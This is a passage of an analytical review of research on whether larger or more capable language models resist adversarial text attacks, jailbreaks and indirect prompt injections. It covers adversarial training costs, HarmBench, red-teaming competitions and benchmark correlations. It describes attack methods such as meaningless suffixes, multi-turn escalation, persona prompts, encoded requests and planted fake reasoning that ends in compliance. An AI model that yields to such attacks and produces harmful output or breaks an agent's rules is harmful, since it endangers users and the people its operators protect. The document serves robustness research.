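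The evidence on refusals also comes from a single family, Qwen2.5, whose models were trained less uniformly across sizes than Pythia's. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the others on 10.5 trillion each. Alibaba may also have varied the safety training across sizes, and the kind of safety training made a large difference in Meade and colleagues' tests.

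The study includes no chat models without safety training. A direct comparison would be difficult, because a model that never learned to refuse has no refusals to overcome. Researchers could instead train every size in one model family on the same refusal examples, vary the number of examples, and attack the resulting models. The larger models' advantage should grow with the number of examples if they learn more from each one, but it should appear even with the fewest examples if they are just better at recognising harmful requests.

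### What adversarial training cost and achieved

The team adversarially trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked part of the training data, added the results to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. They made the attack stronger as training went on, because otherwise it would soon have stopped fooling the classifier. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

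On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. On Spam, this training cut one attack's success from 50% to under 10% with just 0.001% of the compute used in pretraining.

Increasing model size took much more compute than adversarial training to get a similar result. On IMDB, where size helped most, using a far larger model cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training cut attack success from 95% to 2% with less than 2% of the pretraining compute. A developer who cares only about robustness to this kind of attack should therefore spend the compute on adversarial training. Most developers build larger models for other reasons, though, and get whatever robustness comes with size without using extra compute.

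Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute overall, because they use more compute on each example. In one case from the July version, a classifier with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds of training than one with 44.7 million was after four, and its training took slightly less compute.

More training may not let small models keep closing the gap with larger ones. After 30 rounds, each size in the July experiments seemed to have levelled off, with the larger models at lower attack success rates. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* cautions that the small models would need many more rounds to confirm this, since each round takes much less compute for them. It adds that the larger models' efficiency matters most when attacked examples are scarce, as when people have to write them by hand. Safety training for chat models often relies on handwritten examples.

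### Attacks that differed from the training

According to the older literature, defences fail against attacks they were not trained on. The results for the adversarially trained classifiers were more mixed, because their protection held up better under some changes than others.

Protection carried over well to similar attacks. Classifiers trained against GCG also resisted both the weaker BEAST attack and GCG run for twice as many steps. Model size made little difference in either case.

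Different versions of the study gave opposite results on whether training on a weak attack protects larger or smaller models better against a strong one. In the July 2024 version, the team trained classifiers on RandomToken, the weak attack, and tested them with GCG, the strong one. GCG's success rate fell below 25% on models with more than 100 million parameters but stayed near 70% or higher on smaller ones. The researchers thought this transfer might appear only in sufficiently large models. In the published version, GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models gained little protection.

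One possible reason for the reversal is that the later tests were stronger. The July experiment ran GCG for 10 steps, while the later experiments included tests of 128 steps, and a defence that stops a short attack may fail against a long one. Howe and colleagues suspect that training on random strings teaches a model a simple rule, such as being suspicious of odd text at the end, which helps a small model but adds little to what a large one already does. The claim that only large models can transfer protection from weak attacks to strong ones did not hold up in the team's later work.

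The team also trained classifiers on attack strings at the end of the prompt, then tested them with strings inserted 90% of the way through. Larger Pythia models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones gained protection more slowly or stopped improving. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model handled the change on Spam, but not on the harder Harmless task.

When the researchers placed the string at the start of the prompt, keeping the same attack method and the same kind of meaningless text, no size of model was reliably protected. They ran this test only once for each model because it took much more computing time, so small differences between the models' results mean little.

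The FAR.AI post had suggested that a large model might learn a rule such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. A somewhat looser version of that rule, covering odd text near the end, would explain both results, but it would be useless against a jailbreak written in ordinary sentences. The evidence here comes from classifiers, but it supports a weaker form of the older claim about defences. Training protected models against slightly different attacks, and larger models could handle somewhat bigger differences, but the protection failed well before the attacks became as varied as real jailbreaks.

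Howe and colleagues also briefly tested a defence based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. A filter could reject any prompt containing a very unlikely passage. But BEAST attacks raised the highest perplexity in the text in only two of 21 examples. Perplexity also varied so much among normal texts that any cutoff would block many harmless prompts or let many attacks through. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to rely on such a filter alone.

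### Doubling the defence budget

A defence can work and still be too expensive to keep up with attackers. To compare costs, the researchers asked how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate, and how that amount grows as the defender does more adversarial training. Write D for the defender's compute, A for the attacker's and c for a constant. Then roughly

A = c · Dˢ,

where s is the slope of the line when both axes of a graph are logarithmic. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute doubles the compute an attacker needs. With a slope of 0.5, doubling the defence compute multiplies the attacker's requirement by only 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The slopes in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

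| Slope s | Increase in attack compute needed when defence compute doubles | Increase in defence compute needed to double the attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 16 times |

In the published results, all the slopes were below 1, and they were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. With a slope below 1, the attacker's advantage grows as both sides increase their compute. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and both sides double their compute ten times, the attacker has 1,024 times as much compute as before but needs only 32 times as much to reach the same success rate.

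The slope describes only growth, and the starting amounts of compute also favoured the attacker. Gleave said in his talk that defenders had to use orders of magnitude more compute than attackers. He added that this may matter less to leading AI companies, which have a lot more compute than he does.

The resources used for adversarial training and for attacks are not directly comparable, however, because a developer trains the model once and an attacker must attack each input separately. At a 2% success rate, an attacker would have to try about 50 inputs to expect one success. Comparing the training with a single attack also understates its value to a developer who faces many attackers.

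Howe and colleagues are still hopeful that size will help defenders. Each model's line rises too slowly for the defender, but the lines for larger adversarially trained models are placed more favorably. They argue that if this trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending.

This is a reasonable reading of the graphs but a weak basis for a forecast. It extends a trend from classifiers of at most about 12 billion parameters to much larger models, and it counts the compute used for adversarial training but not the compute used to build the larger model. It also assumes that attack methods stay the same, although a better search method had already changed the findings once, in July 2023. Gleave himself said in October 2024 that attackers still had a strong advantage, which did not seem to change much with model size, partly because larger models are more valuable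 targets.

He may have become more optimistic about defences since. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a later podcast interview, introduces him as having been "until recently fairly bearish" about them. A FAR.AI leaderboard comparing leading AI developers' safeguards prompted the interview. The leaderboard cannot isolate the effect of model size, because the developers' models and safeguards differ in many other ways.

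The forecast also covers only attacks that use meaningless strings of text. Gleave expected that enough adversarial training could eliminate these attacks, but he was less optimistic about jailbreaks that persuade a model to take on a persona. He suggested that these jailbreaks might become more effective as models improve, because more capable models pick up more of the accidental patterns in their training data. If so, the steady gain among the Qwen2.5 chat models is weak evidence of how well large models resist the jailbreaks that people actually write.

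## Model size and jailbreaks among chat models

Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were steadily harder to attack, but they tested only one family of chat models, and only with short strings of meaningless text. In studies that cover more families, or use attacks written in ordinary language, larger models are often no harder to attack, and some attacks work better on them. Parameter count, training data, general capability, and developers' effort on safety training tend to grow together, and separating them makes the results easier to reconcile.

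### Three sizes and 324 attackers

Anthropic's 2022 study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions. The researchers paid 324 people to try to get harmful replies from the models, without telling them which model they were talking to. These workers made 38,961 attempts.

| Version | How the researchers made it | Harder to attack as it grew? |
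|---|---|---|
| Plain | One example conversation in the prompt | No |
| Prompted | 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No |
| Rejection sampling | The model wrote 16 replies and a scoring model chose the least harmful | No, but hard to attack at every size |
| Human feedback | Reinforcement learning towards replies that the scoring model rated highly | Yes |

The scoring model was trained on the workers' choices between pairs of replies, and it also produced the measurements behind the last column. The workers separately rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with model size for any version.

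Neither measure is fully reliable. The human-feedback models were trained to get high scores from a similar scoring model, so their good scores here may partly reflect that training. The workers' ratings were subjective. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attempts, their agreement with the original worker was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Even if the trend is real, parameter count may not be the only cause. The researchers paired each model with a scoring model of the same size, so the largest model was also trained with the largest scoring model. As measured by the scoring model, rejection sampling made the smallest model roughly as hard to attack as the largest human-feedback model, which had 19 times as many parameters. It did so partly by making the replies evasive.

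Models without safety training showed no benefit from size, which fits Gehman and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 was about as prone to toxic output as a small GPT-2. The older claim that size alone doesn't help therefore held. The disagreement is about whether size helps once a model has safety training.

### Families from 7 to 70 billion parameters

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, covering sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, using the paper's set of 510 harmful tasks and its standard procedure for testing attacks. GCG, the search that Zou and colleagues introduced, succeeded 31.8% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and 30.2% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter version.

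Robustness to jailbreaks varied far more between model families than between sizes within a family. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training data and methods matter much more than model size, and noted that this revised Anthropic's finding.

The two results can both be right. HarmBench's comparison starts at 7 billion parameters, halfway through the range Howe and colleagues tested, so it could have missed gains from very small models learning to recognise harmful requests. That would not explain Anthropic's trend, which continued to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic also gave models of every size the same kind of safety training, while HarmBench tested models as their developers had released them. Few model families come in more than a handful of sizes, so a modest trend within a family would be hard to detect.

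For most tasks, HarmBench's classifier counts a reply as harmful if the model clearly tried to do what the attacker asked, even if the result is wrong, so the score doesn't depend on the model's ability. The exception is requests for copyrighted text, which count only if the text appears in the reply. Attacks succeeded more often against the largest models on these requests, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller models could not reproduce the text.

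### Small models, plain requests and elaborate attacks

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026; not the Wang and colleagues who built AdvGLUE) tested 59 small models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. The tests used 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, one of which was asking the question directly.

They calculated a rank correlation, ρ, between model size and attack success. It runs from −1 to +1 and is positive if attacks succeed more often on larger models. For the average over all methods, ρ was +0.11, with a p-value of 0.51 after adjustment for the number of tests, so the correlation could easily be chance. Larger models tended to do worse against two attacks written largely in meaningful language, AutoDAN (ρ = +0.44) and SimpleAdaptive (ρ = +0.50), both with adjusted p-values below 0.01.

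The p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. Models from the same family share data and methods, so the 59 models are not independent cases. Seven of them are versions of TinyLlama, all the same size.

The paper's detailed results for Alibaba's Qwen3 family show more clearly what the average hides. The table gives the percentage of the 70 questions on which each method obtained a harmful reply. Wang and colleagues added the largest model for comparison.

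| Method | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 35.7 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| PEZ (adds meaningless text) | 43.4 | 29.1 | 20.9 | 20.3 |
| AutoDAN (varies written jailbreaks) | 48.6 | 70.0 | 48.6 | 10.0 |
| SimpleAdaptive (written jailbreak plus added text) | 41.4 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 95.7 |
| Average of all 12 methods | 45.2 | 50.4 | 40.5 | 40.6 |

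The 14-billion-parameter model refused plain requests most often, but SimpleAdaptive jailbroke it almost every time. An evaluation that used only plain requests would have ranked it the safest of the four. AutoDAN's success rate rose and then fell as model size increased, perhaps because the smallest model couldn't follow the attack and the largest recognized it, though results from one model family and 70 questions can't establish that. The average changes by less than ten points across the four sizes, which on its own would suggest that size hardly matters.

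A smaller comparison points the other way but is inconclusive. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 250 prompts on each. Larger models tended to be safer, but the correlation was not significant (ρ = −0.64, p = 0.12). With only seven models, ρ has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The paper concludes that size does not significantly predict robustness. That is true of this test, but a sample this small gives little evidence about whether a real effect exists. A correlation of −0.64 would be strong if it held in a larger sample.

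The correlation also depends on which replies count as successful jailbreaks. The ρ of −0.64 counts both harmful and partly harmful replies, as judged by Phi-4, one of the seven models tested. If only the replies Phi-4 rated fully harmful count, the paper's figures give a ρ of about +0.32. Those replies made up 2.6% of the total, so a few of them can change how the models rank.

Niloy and Rahaman acknowledge that they had not yet validated their scoring against human labels, and that a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. They also report that their simpler backup method, which looked for standard refusal phrases, recognised only straight apostrophes. It therefore counted at least 49 refusals that Llama 3.1 wrote with curly apostrophes as successful attacks, which made the model appear more than twice as vulnerable as the older Llama 3.

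### Why ability can help the attacker

A BERT classifier that captures more of a film review's meaning should be more likely to label it correctly. It may still have weaknesses, but capturing more of the meaning doesn't help an attacker. The T5 results are consistent with this, since the larger classifiers resisted synonym swaps far better.

An attacker needs a chat model to understand the jailbreak, which may hide the harmful request in a long story, a code or a gradual conversation. A model that cannot follow the jailbreak cannot supply the forbidden answer. Wang and colleagues tested two MobiLlama models, the smaller of which has half a billion parameters. It answered 52.9% of plain harmful requests, but produced harmful replies only 1.4% of the time against Crescendo, a method that begins with harmless conversation and moves towards the forbidden topic over several turns. Good safety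 training can hardly explain the low figure, since the model answered about half of the harmful requests when asked directly.

Wang and colleagues checked whether models resisted elaborate attacks simply because they lost track of what was being asked. They used another model to rate how relevant each reply was to the attacker's goal, and found the least relevant replies in the families that best resisted these attacks. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fit this explanation. Models with higher scores were less likely to answer plain harmful requests (ρ = −0.71) but more likely to be jailbroken by Crescendo (+0.54) and SimpleAdaptive (+0.55).

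In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks, which Niloy and Rahaman summarise as competing objectives and failures of generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to do what users ask but also to refuse some requests. An attacker can look for a request that the model can refuse only by breaking another instruction it has learned to obey. Anthropic's researchers had described a case in 2022. When they informally tested their human-feedback model, they found that asking it to play a malevolent character produced harmful replies, which they attributed to the model's helpfulness. The attack did not appear in the data from their paid workers. A sentiment classifier has only one task, so it has no such conflict for an attacker to exploit.

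Safety training fails to generalise when it does not cover the full range of the model's abilities. A model may learn to read many languages and simple codes in pretraining but see examples of refusal mostly in plain English. It can then understand requests in forms that it has hardly learned to refuse. Wang and colleagues report that large models are typically vulnerable to requests in less common languages, while the small models in their study seldom were, because they knew those languages poorly.

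Niloy and Rahaman's results fit this explanation less well than their headline suggests. Encoded or disguised requests drew harmful or partly harmful replies 62.3% of the time, the highest rate of any type they tried. But their judge rated only 7.1% of the replies fully harmful.

Hendrycks and colleagues showed that broader pretraining made BERT-era models more robust to unfamiliar text. In a chat model, broader pretraining without broader safety training can increase the range of requests that the model can help with but has not learned to refuse.

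The earlier conclusion that size alone does not make a model robust also held for chat models, but only partly for the same reason. Earlier researchers saw accuracy and robustness as largely separate, so a better model might be just as easy to break. That still describes attacks that use meaningless strings, which worked about equally well on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. But in jailbreaks written in ordinary language, attackers can use the model's growing ability against it, and nothing in the BERT results suggested that.

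The same ability can also help the defender, because a model that can interpret a disguised request may also detect its purpose. Which effect is larger depends on the attack and, to a great extent, on the safety training.

### Same size, different training

Much of the variation in attack success is unrelated to model size. The seven versions of TinyLlama in Wang and colleagues' study all have 1.1 billion parameters, yet average attack success on them ranged from 25.7% to 58.8%, a wider spread than across the four sizes of Qwen3.

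MiniCPM's developers released a 2-billion-parameter model in two versions, one trained on example replies and the other trained further with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. The extra stage raised average attack success from 41.7% to 60.5%, and success with plain requests from 18.6% to 45.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this stage can weaken refusals the model learned earlier if the preferred replies are chosen mostly for being helpful.

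The length of text a model can handle also affects how often jailbreaks succeed. Microsoft released two versions of Phi-3-mini, one of which accepts prompts about 32 times as long as the other. AutoDAN, which uses long prompts, succeeded on 17.1% of questions with the shorter-prompt version and 32.9% with the longer-prompt version.

Models pretrained on more text tended to resist simple attacks better, but not elaborate ones. The correlation between the amount of pretraining text and attack success was −0.49 for plain requests and −0.52 for PEZ, but +0.14 for Crescendo and +0.15 for SimpleAdaptive. The negative correlations may partly reflect that developers who could afford more pretraining also spent more on safety. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their analysis is observational, because public models of the same family often differ in undisclosed ways.

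### What the public competitions found

In large competitions with cash prizes, skilled attackers have tried to break bigger commercial models. Both competitions described here tested agents, which are chat models connected to tools such as email or a web browser. Many of the attacks were indirect prompt injections, instructions that the attacker plants in a document or web page for the agent to read. This differs from a user seeking a forbidden answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

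*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and every model failed at least once on every type of violation. The paper finds limited correlation between robustness and size or capability. By the paper's account, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and considerably more capable, but it was not proportionally more robust. Similarly, o3-mini and o4-mini performed about equally well in general tests but differed substantially under attack.

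The paper acknowledges a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and attack success, but argues that individual models depart from it too often for it to be dependable. That is a fair warning to anyone choosing a model, though the exceptions don't rule out an average tendency.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the relationship between capability and attack success. In its contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31 (p = 0.3). Even if that correlation is exactly right, capability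 would account for only about a tenth of the variation between models. Thirteen models are too few to rule out either a moderate effect or no effect.

Within families, more capable models seemed to resist attacks better. In descending order of capability, attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. The pattern did not hold across families. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on one and 4.8% on the other. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability, much as Mazeika and colleagues had concluded about size.

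### When the attacker grows too

TextFooler was the same program whether it attacked a small classifier or a large one, but attackers of chat models can use other language models to write their prompts, so their methods improve as models do. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues therefore studied the capability gap between attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025).

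They took 22 open models, removed their safety training so that they would agree to act as attackers, and set them against 29 targets, making more than 600 pairs. Each attacker used up to four methods that imitate human persuasion, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. They measured capability by a model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Write a for the attacker's share, t for the target's and ASR for the attack success rate. The gap is

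δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)),

and for most targets the results lay close to

logit(ASR) = k · δ + b.

The typical target had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With those values, an attacker that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro would succeed about 68% of the time against a target that scores 40%, 31% against a target that also scores 62%, and 5% against one that scores 85%.

On this evidence, more capable models are safer from any given attacker, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' results on elaborate attacks. Differences in the targets and attack methods may explain this. Most of Wang and colleagues' models were small enough that they could fail to understand an attack. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers had many tries and could adjust their prompts to the target's replies, so failing to understand was less likely to protect a weak target. Perhaps attacks succeed more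 often as targets become better able to follow them, then less often once targets can recognise them. AutoDAN's results on Qwen3 fit this pattern, but SimpleAdaptive's do not.

Four targets, three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were far more robust than the curve predicted from their capability. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to safety training, noting that Llama 2 also refuses some harmless requests and that Llama 3 appears to have been trained on attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Safety effort can therefore outweigh a large difference in capability, but a developer may not maintain that advantage in later models.

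The paper forecasts that human attackers will become less effective as models become more capable than people. It represents a person as a model that scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and assumes that current attack methods remain typical. The first assumption is doubtful, since a score on academic questions is a crude measure of how well someone can deceive a chatbot. People also reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, which, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, their automated attackers did not do. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had better safety training, so safety training, rather than capability, could explain part of the curve.

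People broke all 13 models in the 2026 competition, but that does not refute the forecast, which is about success rates. Even at a success rate as low as 0.5%, an attacker with a few hundred tries could expect to succeed at least once.

Average attack success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score. A model's capability stays fixed after release, while attackers can keep switching to better models. Being larger than today's attackers may therefore protect a model for a while, but not permanently.

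### Longer reasoning at answer time

A developer can also increase the computation a model uses for each reply by having it write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. This is a separate kind of scale from model size because it adds no parameters. BERT classifiers had no equivalent, since they used the same amount of computation on every text of a given length.

According to Panfilov and colleagues' summary, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba and colleagues, 2025) reported that attacks succeed less often when the defending model reasons more. The effect was weaker and less regular in the agent competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reported that switching on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning barely helped o3-mini. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,449 attacks that had worked on at least one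 model. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time on the version of Kimi K2 that reasons and 35% on the version that does not. Some had been included because they had already worked on the reasoning version, so the real difference may be larger. But this is only one pair of models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in that contest, had reasoning switched on.

What a model learns to reason about seems to matter as much as how long it reasons. Wang and colleagues tested two small models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. When given a harmful question, the small models nearly always began by working out how to answer it, without considering whether they should. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 27.1% of plain harmful requests, and the 7-billion-parameter model answered 51.4%. Two other models of the smaller size were trained on examples that included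 reasoning about safety. The average attack success rate was 6.7% for one and 1.6% for the other, compared with 28.9% for the ordinary model of that size.

Attackers can now also imitate a model's reasoning. In the 2026 competition, the most successful of 27 strategies was to plant text that looked like the model's own reasoning and ended in a decision to comply. It worked in 4.3% of attempts. The organisers had switched reasoning off in most of the models, so it is unclear whether models with reasoning switched on would be easier or harder to fool this way.

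## Whether adversarial text benchmarks rank chat models as jailbreak tests do

The evidence suggests that AdvGLUE and similar benchmarks don't show which chat models resist jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues, who built AdvGLUE in 2021, hoped it would be a reliable diagnostic tool for researchers developing robust models. Chat models that score well on adversarial text are mostly the more capable ones, and in the two studies that allow a comparison, from 2023 and 2024, more capable models resisted jailbreaks no better than others and sometimes worse. Developers therefore probably can't use these benchmarks to avoid much of the slow and expensive testing for jailbreaks.

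### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Five invented models show how to calculate the rank correlation ρ from two rankings.

| Invented model | Rank on adversarial text | Rank on resisting jailbreaks | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

For n models with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

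The squared rank differences add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − 6·36/120 = −0.8. Anyone who chose among these models by their text scores would pick A or B, the two easiest to jailbreak. But five models are too few to prove much, since two random rankings of five models would agree or disagree at least this strongly about 13% of the time.

### Comparing each benchmark with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. The title refers to presenting a gain in ability as progress on safety.

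They started with 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and ran them on 26 chat models and 27 base models. A base model has only been through pretraining. They rescaled the scores on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of tests that varies most from model to model. If B is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model, and w is the list of weights, the capability scores are

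c = Bw.

Among the chat models, c ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in test scores among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models.

Finally, they calculated the correlation ρ between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer. The jailbreak score was the share of attacks that failed. They sent the harmful requests from HarmBench in four forms: unchanged, inside jailbreak templates written by people, rewritten by another language model (a method called TAP), and with meaningless strings from GCG added. AdvGLUE++ is a later extension of AdvGLUE with attacks fitted to open chat models.

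| Benchmark | ρ with capability, base models | ρ with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | +0.745 | +0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | +0.190 to +0.764, depending on task | +0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ | +0.213 to +0.629, depending on task | +0.458 |
| HarmBench, plain requests | −0.655 | −0.182 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | −0.792 | −0.314 |
| HarmBench, TAP | −0.787 | −0.428 |
| HarmBench, GCG | −0.615 | −0.284 |

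For chat models, ANLI is nearly another test of general ability. Its scores correlate with capability at 0.815, the same correlation Ren and colleagues cite between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The 12 ability tests had an average correlation of only 0.675 with one another.

Adding attacks to the GLUE tasks did not make chat models' scores less correlated with capability. The correlation was 0.655 for AdvGLUE and 0.617 for the ordinary GLUE tasks. A developer could therefore raise a model's AdvGLUE score just by making it more capable, then advertise the higher score as better security.

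All the jailbreak correlations are negative, meaning that attacks tended to succeed more often on more capable models. The results give no sign that capability protected chat models from these jailbreaks, but the evidence that it made them more vulnerable is weak. With 26 models, ρ has to reach about 0.39 in either direction to be statistically significant, and only the TAP result does. Eight of the 26 also belong to the Qwen1.5 family, so they are not independent cases.

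The correlations for base models are much stronger, but they are weak evidence about jailbreaks because these models haven't been trained to refuse. Only the results for chat models fairly test the older claim. A weak base model may respond to a harmful request with rambling text that doesn't count as an attempt to answer, while a stronger one writes something that does. This would explain why capability has a correlation of −0.655 with safety even for plain requests.

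### Limits on how well the rankings could agree

Ren and colleagues compared each benchmark with capability, but did not compare the text benchmarks directly with the jailbreak tests. A text benchmark and a jailbreak test could in principle rank models somewhat similarly even if scores on one rise with capability and scores on the other fall.

Their figures do limit how far the two can agree. Let T be a model's rank on adversarial text, J its rank on resisting jailbreaks and C its rank on capability. A rank correlation is an ordinary correlation calculated on ranks, so the three correlations have to satisfy

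ρ(T,C)·ρ(J,C) − k ≤ ρ(T,J) ≤ ρ(T,C)·ρ(J,C) + k,

where k = √[(1 − ρ(T,C)²)(1 − ρ(J,C)²)].

For ANLI and the human-written jailbreaks, the product is 0.815 × (−0.314), or about −0.26, and k is about 0.55, so the correlation between the two must lie between −0.81 and +0.29. For ANLI and TAP, the range is −0.87 to +0.17. Among these 26 chat models, then, ANLI was at best a poor guide to resistance against either attack.

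The limits are looser for the other two benchmarks, whose correlation with the human-written jailbreaks could be as high as +0.51 for AdvGLUE and +0.70 for AdvGLUE++. Only a direct comparison could rule out useful agreement for these two.

The choice of models also matters, because all 26 were open models released by mid-2024. A 2025 study by Panfilov and colleagues, which included later models, found that more capable models were harder for a given attacker to jailbreak. If that pattern becomes general, rankings on text benchmarks and jailbreak tests will start to agree, but only because more capable models do better on both. A high AdvGLUE score would then add little evidence of a model's safety beyond its score on a general knowledge test.

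### Two explanations for the difference

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on fixed sets of difficult examples tend to track a model's capability, while scores against attacks that search for the model's weaknesses do not. Part of their evidence comes from image classifiers. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of difficult photographs, had a correlation of 0.979 with accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy under PGD, an attack that adjusts the pixels of each image to fool the model being tested, had a correlation of −0.418 with accuracy on ordinary images.

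The image comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers used different models for the two tests. They tested standard classifiers on ImageNet-A and mainly adversarially trained classifiers against PGD. Stronger adversarial training often reduces accuracy on ordinary images, which could produce a negative correlation by itself.

The explanation also fits the language results poorly. All three sets of jailbreaks came from HarmBench's transfer attacks, which reuse prompts instead of searching for new ones against each model. The jailbreak tests were therefore fixed sets, like ANLI and AdvGLUE, yet their correlations with capability were negative.

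A more likely reason is that ANLI tests whether a model can work out the right answer to a hard question, which capable models are good at, while a jailbreak test checks whether it declines to answer. Greater ability can help the model refuse, but it can also help the attacker get an answer.

Another of Ren and colleagues' results supports this. RuLES is a benchmark of 14 text-based scenarios in which a model has to obey a set of rules. Capability predicted chat models' scores less well when the user tried to trick the model into breaking a rule, for example by giving a misleading interpretation of it. The correlation was 0.161 in those tests, compared with 0.416 in the simple ones.

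### Eight models that took both tests

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the same models on both adversarial text and jailbreak prompts. Boxin Wang had also led the work on AdvGLUE.

For the jailbreak test, each model continued texts that tend to lead to abuse, first under ordinary instructions and then under instructions to disregard its developer's rules and be offensive. The researchers generated 25 continuations of each text and kept the highest toxicity score from Perspective API, the program that Gehman and colleagues had used. The safety scores below are 100 minus the average of those highest scores (on a scale of 0 to 100), averaged over four sets of texts, so a higher score means a safer model.

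| Model | Accuracy on adversarial text (%) | Safety score, ordinary instructions | Safety score, jailbreak instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.0 | 75.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7 | 77.5 | 16.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 52.2 | 46.4 | 9.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.0 | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 46.4 | 30.6 | 12.8 |
| MPT-7B | 46.2 | 55.9 | 25.0 |
| RedPajama-7B-Instruct | 44.8 | 23.6 | 12.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 44.0 | 47.9 | 29.9 |

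The correlation between text accuracy and safety is +0.52 under ordinary instructions and −0.48 under jailbreak instructions. GPT-4 has the highest text accuracy and the lowest safety score under jailbreak instructions. Falcon has the lowest text accuracy but the second-highest safety score under jailbreak instructions, mainly because they changed its behaviour much less than GPT-4's.

Neither correlation is statistically significant, since with eight models ρ would have to reach about 0.74. The negative one also depends heavily on individual models, weakening to −0.21 without GPT-4 and strengthening to −0.64 without Llama 2. These results can't establish that models more robust to adversarial text are more vulnerable to jailbreaks, but they also don't support the idea that robustness to adversarial text predicts robustness to jailbreaks.

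The scoring may also make the two measures differ, because the researchers by default counted a refusal to classify a text as a wrong answer. A model that refuses too readily would then score lower on adversarial text but higher on jailbreak tests. This may have affected Llama 2 Chat, which resisted the jailbreak instructions far better than any other model but answered only 31.75% of the sentiment questions correctly, well below the rate for guessing.

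The jailbreak test measured only offensive language, so it can't show how the models would rank on requests for dangerous information.

### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 78.2% on AdvGLUE, and GPT-3.5 scored 67.4% with the same instructions. The best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard scored 65.8%.

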